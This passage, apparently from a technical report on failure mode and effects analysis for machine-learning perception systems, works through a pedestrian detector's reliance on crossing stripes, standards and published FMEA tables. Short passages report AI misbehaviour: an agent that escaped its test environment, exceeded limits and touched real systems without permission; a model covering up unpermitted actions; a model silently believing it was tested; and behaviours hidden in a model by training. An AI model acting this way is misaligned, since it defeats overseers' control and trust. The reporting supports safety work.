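| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |

All five detectors missed many more objects and reported fewer boxes overall. Faster R-CNN's misses more than tripled. However, these increases are relative, so they would look large even if the detectors had missed few objects at first. The test covered 30 classes, such as vehicles, animals and furniture, so it does not show how much a new background would matter for pedestrians.

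Most of the missed objects had no low-confidence box, so Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that the detectors often failed to form a suitable box at all. If so, a car maker could not recover many of these objects by lowering the confidence threshold, which is how Taylor and colleagues recovered objects missed at night.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also measured how well each object o suited its new background c with *normalised pointwise mutual information*,

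NPMI(o, c) = log[P(o, c) / (P(o) · P(c))] / −log P(o, c),

where P(o, c) is the share of images that show the object in that kind of scene. The value is −1 if the two never occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. If detectors simply relied on familiar surroundings, they should do best at the highest values. They did best at intermediate ones and worse towards both ends. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that in a very typical scene, the detectors depend on more specific context that the new background does not provide. "Relies on familiar surroundings" would therefore be too simple a row for these detectors.

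An object pasted into another photograph may look odd for reasons unrelated to context. To rule this out, the researchers also ranked 36,335 objects in unedited photographs by how well they suited their scenes, and found the same pattern. This second result is a correlation and could have other causes, since objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden. Neither test has the other's weakness, so together they make a good case that context matters to these detectors.

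The engineer needs to show that the model relies on the stripes in particular. A test like *ContextShift* replaces the whole background, which changes the road, the buildings and the light along with any stripes, so she can learn from it that something around the pedestrian matters, but not what.

### What a saliency map adds

Many engineers would look for the cause with a *saliency map*, which colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the output. If the maps for pedestrians highlight the crossing, the detector seems to rely on the crossing. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such evidence is reliable by training networks for which they already knew what each one relied on.

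In one test, the networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. For other networks, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead, and they repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They used the spurious score to confirm that each network trained with a cue relied on it and that the normal networks did not.

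They then compared the maps from four methods with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They used a measure of image similarity on which random images score close to 0 and anything above 0.75 counts as high.

| Images with a tag | Similarity if the network relies on the tag | Similarity if it ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
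| Dogs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network ignored it, perhaps because a tag is conspicuous and has sharp edges. With the simplest method, the map for dogs resembled the ideal more closely for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A bright crossing in a saliency map therefore does not show that the detector relies on the crossing. For the blurred background, no method gave a reliable indication, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

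An engineer who does not yet suspect the tag has a harder task, because she may be looking only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that reliant and normal networks produced for such images and concluded that the maps would not alert her. Their figures only partly support this. For hands, the similarity was high for one method (0.75) but weak for the other three (0.35 to 0.39). An engineer could still miss this difference, because she usually has no normal network to compare hers with.

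*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure of whether explanations reveal unknown cues and rates some methods more favorably. The two results need not conflict, since a program may detect a difference between two sets of maps that a person would never notice.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also tested people. They showed 200 participants a classifier of dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw saliency maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a named concept such as "stripes" affects the output. A control group saw only the predictions. These are the median answers:

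| What participants saw | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, with warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The warning told participants which spurious cues there might be. Only the group with TCAV clearly rejected the reliant model, and only when warned. The warning also lowered the median for the normal model from 4 to 3 in two of the four groups, including the one with TCAV, so it may have worked partly by making participants more distrustful in general.

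An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on stripes can use TCAV or a saliency map to look for evidence, but she can also test this directly by painting the stripes out of the images. Saliency maps would be more valuable if they helped her find cues she had not thought of, but they performed worst at this.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that saliency maps and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "activity" related to human emotions because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they searched. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation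 against explicit alternatives. For the pedestrian detector, an easy first alternative would be an untrained copy. If the copy's maps also highlight the crossing, the detector's maps are no evidence of what it learned.

### Cues in vision-language models

The networks in these experiments learned one task from one labelled dataset, whereas a vision-language model learns from a far larger and more varied collection showing people in many places. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues expected that larger datasets alone would not remove shortcuts, and tests of vision-language models in 2025 supported this expectation.

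In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) combined the language model GPT-4 with object detectors to find spurious cues without human help. They found that vision-language models recognised objects less accurately when the usual cues were missing. When a cue was present without the object, the models became more than ten times as likely to report the object anyway. Reliance on stripes can cause the same two errors in the pedestrian detector.

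*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from GPT-4o's errors on questions about real images. People and a vision-language model selected the errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, and the paper used synthetic images to check that the cue was responsible. The resulting collection has 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one realistic question and ten synthetic ones. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly.

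That figure is a poor guide to how often such models fail in ordinary use, because the collection consists of cases chosen for their difficulty. The models tested also date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. The procedure is still useful for an FMEA. It starts with observed errors, proposes a cue for each, and keeps the cue only if edited or synthetic images confirm it. Automatic suggestions help find cues that nobody suspects, but a program that relies on a language model for suggestions will miss any cue the model doesn't generate.

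### Looking for the cause inside the network

If an engineer could read the detector's rule from its weights, she would not need to guess which cues it uses. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey with authors from more than a dozen organisations, described the problems the field had not yet solved.

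Two leading interpretability teams have since stopped aiming for a complete explanation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. This includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, such as a model's attempts to cover up actions it was not allowed to take, which is much like filling in the cause column of an FMEA after an incident.

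Existing tools already help with this in part. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that leaves out too much leads to a poor reconstruction, so the descriptions become more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this.

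The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings in other ways. For example, they varied the prompt to help test a suspicion they had formed using the tool. This is an intervention on the input, much like painting out the stripes.

Single neurons can also provide clues about what a model has learned to rely on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in language models by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but needed no labels. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through additional training.

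In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that a complete account is out of reach and argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. One neuron in an older image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as a sign that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata attributes most such cases to correctable flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to that network, he found at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of a modern language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron responses had one main function. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single function.

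If he is right, Salay and colleagues were too pessimistic about finding functions inside a network, and an engineer might find a neuron in the pedestrian detector that responds to crossing stripes. Finding that neuron would not be enough to justify the row, because a detector can respond to stripes without using them to find people. She would also have to switch the neuron off and check whether the detector began to miss people on crossings whom it had found before.

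## What standards and published tables call the failure mode

Suppose the engineer switches that neuron off, the detector begins to miss people on crossings, and she concludes that the detector relies on stripes. She still has to decide which column of the FMEA table this finding belongs in. Road-vehicle standards help her order the events by connecting the training data, the model, the input, the output and the car in a single chain. But the chain alone doesn't settle which link is the failure mode, and published FMEA tables for learned models differ on which one they label that way.

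### From the training images to the brakes

ISO 26262 covers cars that behave dangerously because their electronics or software are faulty. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers dangerous behavior without such a fault, for instance when the software can't perceive the car's surroundings correctly. The near miss with the man between the vans falls under ISO 21448, since nothing in the detector broke.

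ISO calls the underlying shortfall a *functional insufficiency*, which can be in the specification or in the system's performance. A draft of ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification, possibly incomplete, "leading to hazardous behaviour in combination with one or more triggering conditions". One of the draft's examples is a system that can't handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives an example of a performance insufficiency, an object detector that finds too few obstacles.

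A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of a scenario that can set off the hazard. It activates the insufficiency, the component produces a wrong output, and the output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole car. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, extends the chain backwards to the root causes of the insufficiency. For the pedestrian detector, the links are as follows:

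| Link | The near miss | Kind of row |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause in data or design | Most pedestrians in the training images stand on crossings | None of the three |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector relies on crossing stripes | Internal cause |
| Triggering condition | A half-hidden person at night, away from any crossing | Input condition |
| Wrong output | No box on the man | Output error |
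| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake | None (failure effect) |

The detector missed the man because it relied on stripes and the street was dark. Relying on stripes does no harm on a bright crossing, and a detector that didn't rely on them might have found him in the dark street. Avižienis and colleagues described the same pattern in the billing program, where the forgotten leap year did no damage until 29 February.

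*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) applies the chain to an automated car behind a truck carrying plates of ice. The car can observe the load of the vehicle in front only to a limited extent, so it doesn't adjust its distance when there is ice on the truck. Its specification contains a second insufficiency, an inadequate evasive manoeuvre, which matters only once the ice falls. A team that recorded only "truck with ice" would not know whether the sensors or the manoeuvre was at fault.

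The links match the three kinds of row only approximately. ISO counts foreseeable misuse as a triggering condition, such as a driver thinking a function is on when it is off, and no property of the camera image would reveal that. An insufficiency also need not be an internal cause. An engineer could enter "finds too few obstacles", which is a statistic about outputs, or "relies on crossing stripes", which is a claim about the model's decision rule, at the same link.

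The definition in the ISO draft also depends on later effects. A functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour by definition, and engineers are to call it "potential" until they have established that it can. They would have to know the effect of the reliance on stripes before they could name it properly. Campean and colleagues had a similar problem when they had to judge the effect of a late speed limit to name the failure mode.

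The chain covers outputs that are accurate but dangerous, which a list of output errors leaves out. When the lane-keeping function follows obsolete markings, its output matches its labels. But the requirement to follow every visible marking is an insufficiency of specification, and roadworks are the triggering condition.

ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which is how the missed pedestrian would otherwise be classified. They have a separate standard because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it.

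### The chain in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), proposes a causal model of how functional insufficiencies arise in an AI system. Developers use the model to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. According to ISO, the document covers harm from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. In that phrase, "insufficiency" describes the output, whereas in ISO 21448 it describes a specification or a system's performance. An engineer who finds the word in a published table should check which of these the author meant.

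Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, summarise safety analysis under ISO/PAS 8800 as looking first for faults and AI errors that could violate a safety requirement, then for their causes, and then for countermeasures. They recommend FMEA as one of several methods for this. The order suggests a table with the error as the failure mode, but they also mention a "functional insufficiency effect analysis", whose name has "functional insufficiency" in place of FMEA's "failure mode".

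Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. While the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, so it offers hands-off driving. The parallel road is the triggering condition and the wrong location is the output error, which an analysis of causes traces to a possible learning problem. They rate the scenario below the lowest safety level under ISO 26262, so ordinary quality management would be enough. They give it the same scores for severity and driver control under ISO 21448, but that standard requires further risk assessment whenever both scores are above zero. The choice of standard can therefore determine whether anyone analyses the learning problem.

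ISO marked the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, but the two preliminary projects listed as revisions, 8800-1 and 8800-2, both have the status "abandon". A revision could still appear under another number.

### A weakness of the model as the failure mode

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, places the failure mode in the middle of the causal chain. He suggests that an analysis similar to an FMEA would start with "the various types of insufficiencies (failure modes)" that could violate a safety goal, and then look for their causes, which are limitations of the training data or the model's architecture. He leaves faults in the hardware and software that run the model to the existing functional safety standards.

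In this scheme, the missed pedestrian is a consequence of the failure mode but not yet a safety-related failure. Many systems process the model's output further before acting on it, for example by checking whether it is plausible or comparing it with a second calculation. Burton uses the term "safety-related failure" only if this step doesn't compensate enough for the wrong output and the system can therefore act unsafely. If the car's tracking software still had a record of the man from earlier images, a missing box in one image might do no harm.

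To decide whether a system is safe enough, Burton uses a contract between assumptions and guarantees. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for such a contract. Engineers must also state what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the model should find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. The contract then requires that

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

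where A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions about the operating domain, M(i) is the system's output, and G means that this output meets the guarantees. Nobody can check every possible input, so in practice the requirement becomes

P(the output meets the guarantees | the input meets the assumptions) ≥ acceptance limit.

This test measures outputs, so it can show that the detector misses too many people, but not whether the cause is crossing stripes, poor contrast or something else. Burton acknowledges that such tests will usually not be enough and wants separate evidence that each insufficiency stays within bounds. A team that follows him will therefore need experiments, such as removing the stripes from the images, before it can fill in its failure-mode column with confidence.

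Burton's choice does allow for weaknesses that can't be seen in any single output. For example, one guarantee he discusses concerns the model's confidence. Of all the objects that a detector reports with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should really be there. If only 60% are, the detector is overconfident, but an engineer can't point to one box as the error. "Overconfident" is a reasonable row in Burton's table but would be hard to place in a list of output errors.

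### A row for each way training can go wrong

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) allows an FMEA of a process, a function or an element, and recommends a *process FMEA* for training a model. Manufacturers use process FMEAs to examine the steps in making a part rather than the finished part. In machine learning, the method should uncover sources of bias and other limitations before deployment.

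The report gives little guidance on how to do this, as Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, point out. Their team, from the autonomous-vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, divided the development of a model into eleven steps. These run from requesting data, through collecting and cleaning it, to training, deployment and the analysis of feedback from use. Their template already contains failure modes, causes and controls for each step, which a team adapts to its own project. One row, for the step that prepares the data for training, reads as follows:

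| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Machine learning pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Potential failure mode of the model | Insufficient data processing |
| Potential pipeline causes | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases |
| Current best practice or process control | Standardize data cleaning procedures |
| Potential effect on the higher-level system or customer | For the team to complete |
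| Severity, occurrence, detection and their product | For the team to complete |
| Recommended actions and owner | For the team to complete |

The heading of the third column refers to the model, but the entry describes work done badly before training began. The entry for the cause also includes an effect, the biases. When explaining the eleven steps, Schmitt and colleagues list poor handling of missing values as a *failure* of this step, and they note that it becomes a cause in the template. They also match their column for causes with the column for effects in an ordinary process FMEA, probably by mistake, since their template has a separate column for effects.

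The same step has two more rows, with the guide words "incorrect" and "too little". Both again list insufficient preprocessing as the failure mode, and only the causes differ, with wrong scaling of the data in one row and poor design of the features the model learns from in the other. A reader therefore learns little more from the failure-mode column than that the step went badly, and has to look at the causes to learn how.

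For the pedestrian detector, the useful row would be under data collection. The template lists incomplete data as something that can lead to an incomplete training set, and a team could make this specific by writing "collects pedestrians mainly on crossings". The detector's reliance on stripes would then be an *effect*, whereas in Burton's table it is the failure mode. The two tables don't contradict each other, because the template covers the training process and Burton's table covers the trained model. They are related in the same way as the spring manufacturer's table and the valve's. A supplier and a car maker could safely use both, as long as they state in each table which item it covers.

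Schmitt and colleagues had not yet shown what the method achieves in a real project. The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), applies it to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and adds two stages. "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. A new "Step 5" covers building the ground truth or, for systems that learn from rewards, the reward signal.

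Both additions fill gaps. A badly cleaned dataset hurts nobody directly, so a team can't give the row a severity score until it knows what the finished system could do. An error in the ground truth can be missing from every count of output errors. If annotators never label people who are half hidden behind vans, a detector that ignores such people will score well. The 2026 paper also introduces scoring criteria made for machine learning, because the usual ones had proved ambiguous. For example, "occurrence" could mean how often a team cleans its data badly or how often the resulting model makes a mistake.

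### One faulty prediction, three scores

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, analyse a hospital's workflow. A scanner produces an image, a model marks organs or possible tumours in it, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. In the table for the model's step, the failure mode is simply "faulty model prediction". It has three causes, each with its own scores:

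| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Mercolli and colleagues warn that the numbers are only examples but explain the reasoning behind them. Hardware failures are rare and obvious, though they can delay treatment. An input outside the model's range will probably produce a result that looks wrong. A model that isn't robust can miss a tumour without anyone noticing, and the patient may then receive the wrong treatment.

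An FMEA normally rates the severity of the effect, so the three causes in this table should have the same severity, because they all have the same effect, "faulty ML output". Their scores differ because "faulty model prediction" covers several outputs: no result, an obviously absurd result, and a plausible result that misses a tumour. If these were separate failure modes, each row would have one severity. The same reason applies to splitting up "incorrect output" in the BSI stop-sign example.

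The table also treats a bad input and a weak model as alternatives. This works for an image from the wrong kind of scanner, but less well for the man between the vans, where a difficult input and a weak model together caused the miss. A team using these example scores would have to choose between a row with a product of 30 and one with a product of 240. The row with 240 is the better choice because dark streets and parked vans are part of a city car's operating domain, but the table has no rule for choosing between the rows.

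At the next step of the workflow, the physicians' interpretation, "faulty ML output" reappears as a *cause*, the failure mode is "faulty data interpretation", and the effect is harm to the patient. Mercolli and colleagues add a fault tree in which a wrong model output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to recognise it. They would therefore lower the model's detectability score in a second round of the analysis. For example, if the score fell from 10 to 2, the product for the non-robust model would drop from 240 to 48, even though the model had not changed. In a car that brakes on its own, nobody checks the detector's output first, so the same weakness would keep its high score unless engineers added another check.

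### Causes and outputs in the same column

Pan and colleagues published their AI-FMEA in September 2026 for a wider range of systems, including language models and agents that use software tools. Their text lists brittleness, miscalibration, shortcut learning, hallucination and unsound reasoning together as model failures. Hallucination is a defect of the output, whereas shortcut learning is a cause of wrong outputs, so one event can be an example of both. For instance, a vision-language model that has learned to associate stripes with people might report a pedestrian on an empty crossing.

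Their text calls shortcut learning a failure, but their table has no row for it. The closest entry is "surface-cue reliance", which describes the same property and is listed as a typical cause of brittleness. A team would notice the brittleness when a small change, such as rewording the prompt, greatly changes the result.

Part of this mixture is deliberate. Pan and colleagues argue that a generative system's function includes its reasoning as well as its answer, so they count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. This fits the ordinary meaning of "failure mode", because what counts as failing depends on what an item is supposed to do. A car maker could apply the same argument to its detector. If it required the detector to find people without relying on crossing stripes, such reliance would violate the requirement and could go in the failure-mode column even if the detector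 had not yet missed anyone.

The argument doesn't justify every row. Drift, typically caused by new users or sensors, is something that happens to a model, not a way it fails. Burton classes a shift in the input distribution as a cause, while Schmitt and colleagues describe undetected "performance drift" as an effect of a lack of feedback from use. Some of this disagreement is about words, because "drift" can mean that the inputs have changed or that the model has become less accurate. A row titled "drift" should at least make clear which of these the team has observed.

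Pan and colleagues label each row with a level: technical component, operational loop (the cycle in which an agent observes, plans and acts), agent conduct, or network and governance. They describe cybersecurity tests in which an agent found a way out of its test environment (component), continued past the intended limits (loop), affected real systems without permission (conduct) and exposed weak oversight (governance). The levels help a reader match each description to its item, but they don't separate drift, brittleness and hallucination, because all three can occur at the component level.

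### The aviation dispute

Aviation engineers have argued about whether a learned model has failure modes at all. Pai (2023) raised the question that August in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety specialists. At the time, SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, were drafting joint guidance on machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983 and ED-324). The first version was to cover models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. The drafters hoped regulators would accept it as a way for manufacturers to show that they comply with the rules.

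According to Pai, opinion on whether learned models have failure modes was divided in the same way as it had been for conventional software. A concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted that learned models have both failure modes and failure rates. Pai thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has neither.

The case against is that a model, like a program, does not wear out, so a rate such as "one failure in 10,000 flights" would describe how often difficult images occur rather than any deterioration in the model.

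In an earlier exchange on the same mailing list, about a general taxonomy of machine-learning failures, specialists disagreed over whether to treat these as ordinary software failures. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Jones (2019) wrote that learned models are essentially programs, and that it is nothing new for programs to behave in ways people don't expect. Hunter (2019) answered that it was too early to dismiss machine-learning failures as just software failures. He compared the field to the period around 2000, when ordinary information technology was spreading rapidly into systems that control physical equipment.

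Supporters of failure rates can answer with a probability over the inputs, as Pai did two years later for the "no entry" signs. Burton measures the failure rate as

λ = inputs that meet the assumptions but violate the guarantees / all inputs that meet the assumptions.

He cautions that this treats all inputs as equally likely, and that nobody can know their true distribution on the road exactly. The difference can be large. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images show half-hidden people at night. The detector fails on 50 of these and on 99 of the remaining 9,900, so λ is about 1.5%. In a city where such scenes make up 5% of the images, the same detector would fail on

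0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.45%.

The objection is therefore right that the failure rate depends on more than the model. An occurrence score can too, provided that the table states the operating domain in which the team measured it. Failure modes are also a separate question from failure rates, since even engineers who refuse to give a detector a rate can distinguish missing a pedestrian from detecting one who isn't there.

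Zeller (2023), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, argues that engineers must assess the weaknesses of the algorithms as well as assessing potential failures in the way proposed by ARP 4761, aviation's standard for safety assessment. This distinction is close to the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for cars. An aviation team could adopt it and keep "failure" for hardware, but it would still need somewhere to record how often the model misses signs.

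The published approaches below differ in both the item they analyse and what they call the failure mode. The last column shows where the detector's reliance on crossing stripes would fall under each approach.

| Source | Item | Failure mode | Filed as cause | Reliance on stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaspour and colleagues, on ISO/PAS 8800 | AI system | Faults and AI errors (they prescribe no column) | Whatever underlies the error, such as a learning problem | Cause |
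| Burton | Trained model | Insufficiency of the model | Limitations of the training data or architecture | Failure mode |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Training process | Poor result of a step, such as insufficient data processing | What went wrong in the step, such as poor handling of missing values | Effect |
| Mercolli and colleagues | Model's step in a clinical workflow | Faulty model prediction | Hardware failure, improper input or non-robust model | Cause |
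| Pan and colleagues | AI system, at four levels | Changed inputs, weaknesses of the model and defects of the output | Depends on the row, such as new sensors or surface-cue reliance | Failure in the text, cause in the table |

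## Whether the rows cover every failure and count each one once

A team wants its rows to cover every possible failure and each failure to appear in only one row, whichever description goes in the failure-mode column. Even an FMEA of ordinary hospital work can miss many failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked two hospital teams' analyses of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics against three years of incident reports from the same hospital trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. The other nine were seven missed doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

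The sample is small and staff don't report every incident, so the 59% share is rough. But omitted doses were the most common type of reported incident, and neither team had a row for them. "Omission" is also the first of the five guide words that produced rows for the pedestrian detector. A team working through those words would have had to ask what happens if a patient gets no dose.

### Wrong outputs can have a complete list

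Suppose engineers test the detector on 10,000 pedestrian appearances and it fails on 480. An appearance is one person passing through the camera's view, however many images that takes. All the counts for this test are invented.

The engineers sort each failure by asking two questions in a fixed order. If a well-placed box has the wrong class, they count the failure under "wrong class" (90 failures). If a box has the right class but the wrong position, they count it under "misplaced" (50). They count everything else under "missed" (340). The last row covers every failure left over from the first two, and the fixed order prevents double counting, so the three rows add up to 480. TIDE's assignment rules work in much the same way.

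The list is complete only for one output format. If the next version of the detector also reports which way a person is walking, it could draw a perfect box but give the wrong direction, and no row would cover that failure. The list also assumes the labels are correct, so it leaves out outputs that match a wrong label, like the lane boundaries that followed obsolete markings. And because this test starts from people who are present, it can't count a "pedestrian" box on a road sign. The engineers need a separate count of false detections, with a different denominator.

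This kind of completeness is easy to achieve. "Missed" covers the man between the vans, a child in a dark coat and a cyclist who has just got off her bicycle. The engineers know it will also cover the next unexpected case, but not what that case will be.

### Twenty conditions make a million combinations

A list of input conditions has no such leftover row that means anything. It also grows very fast. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain, occlusion and "crossing in view", there are

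2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations,

so the 10,000 appearances could cover at most 1% of them.

Software testers have the same problem and usually settle for small groups of conditions. The US standards agency NIST counts them by noting that t conditions with v values each have vᵗ possible settings. For pairs of yes-or-no conditions, that makes

C(20, 2) × 2² = 190 × 4 = 760 value pairs,

and for groups of three it makes 1,140 × 8 = 9,120. One scene has a value for all 20 conditions and therefore covers 190 pairs at once, so eight well-chosen scenes are enough to include all 760.

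Some evidence suggests that testing small groups of values together catches most faults in conventional software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which single values, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of the failures. Combinations of two values caused another 30%, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. None of the faults the article covers took seven values at once to trigger.

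It is unclear whether neural networks behave like this, and an engineer would learn very little about a detector from eight scenes. A program with a faulty rule for a pair of values normally fails whenever that pair triggers the rule, but a detector misses some share of the people in each condition, and estimating that share takes many examples. If two conditions each apply to 5% of people and are unrelated, both apply to one person in 400. To see 50 such people, the team would need about 20,000 appearances for one of the 760 pairs.

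Another advantage of conventional software is that testers get a clue when they have forgotten something. NIST points out that if tests covering the chosen combinations never reach some branch of the program, the testers' list of inputs needs revising. A typical detector does essentially the same arithmetic for every image, so its testers get no such clue.

Developers of automated cars often measure coverage against the list itself. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines scenario class coverage as

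scenario classes observed in test drives / scenario classes in the model.

A team can reach 100% without testing any condition missing from its list, as with the share of CV-HAZOP entries found in a dataset. Choosing the scenarios is still an open problem in practice. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a project to validate such cars. Feng Guo, the project's lead data scientist, said that which scenarios to include is one of the main questions.

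There is no complete list of internal causes to measure coverage against. Any property that correlates with pedestrians in the training images is a candidate, such as crossing stripes, kerbs, upright shapes or camera height, and so is any combination of them. Ordinary tests rule out few of these candidates, as in the stars and moons example. An engineer can add a row called "other causes", but she can't design an experiment for it or estimate how often it occurs until she knows which causes it includes.

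### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A team can estimate how much its list lacks without knowing what is missing. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the conditions that have turned up exactly once. Suppose the engineers file each of the 480 failures under one detailed condition, such as "night, half hidden by a van, no crossing", and 24 of these conditions occur only once. Then

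share of failures from unseen conditions ≈ conditions seen exactly once / all failures = 24 / 480 = 5%.

About one in twenty future failures will happen under a condition that isn't on the list. At the detector's current failure rate, that is about 24 failures in the next 10,000 appearances.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains the formula by treating each observation in turn as if it were the next to arrive. Here, that means checking whether each failure's condition already appears among the other 479 failures. It does not for the 24 failures whose condition occurs only once, so the condition would be new in 5% of cases.

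Software testers already use the estimate to decide whether to keep testing. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records which path each one takes through the code. In one run of 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million.

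With 480 failures instead of millions of inputs, the estimate is much less precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For n = 480, the square root of that is about 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, which is most of the 5% the engineers are trying to estimate. They would need about 6,200 failures to reduce this worst-case error to one percentage point. The error may be smaller for real distributions of failures, but a team can't be sure that it is for its own.

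The estimate also assumes that the failures are independent draws from the same distribution. Counting images instead of people would break this assumption. If every failure lasted for three images, the team would have 1,440 failures and no condition that occurred only once, and the estimate would drop from 5% to zero without any new evidence. The distribution also changes when the cars move to another city or the team retrains the detector, so a figure from last year's model is of little use for this year's.

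#### The answer depends on how fine the rows are

If the engineers use only the three output types, none occurs just once, so the estimate is zero. If they describe every failure so precisely that no two are alike, the estimate is 480/480, or 100%. Each figure is correct for its set of labels, so the team has to decide on the level of detail before counting.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, ran into this with data from wearable motion sensors. They wanted to know how much of a model's future use would fall into states with too little data, and defined

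B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all states x with fewer than τ examples.

With τ = 1, this is the share of use in states nobody has seen, which Good–Turing estimates. Describing a state by activity alone, such as walking or sitting, gave 14 states in the data. Adding the sensor's tilt made 44 and adding the intensity of movement made 78, and the share of use with too little data rose each time. With still finer states, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples.

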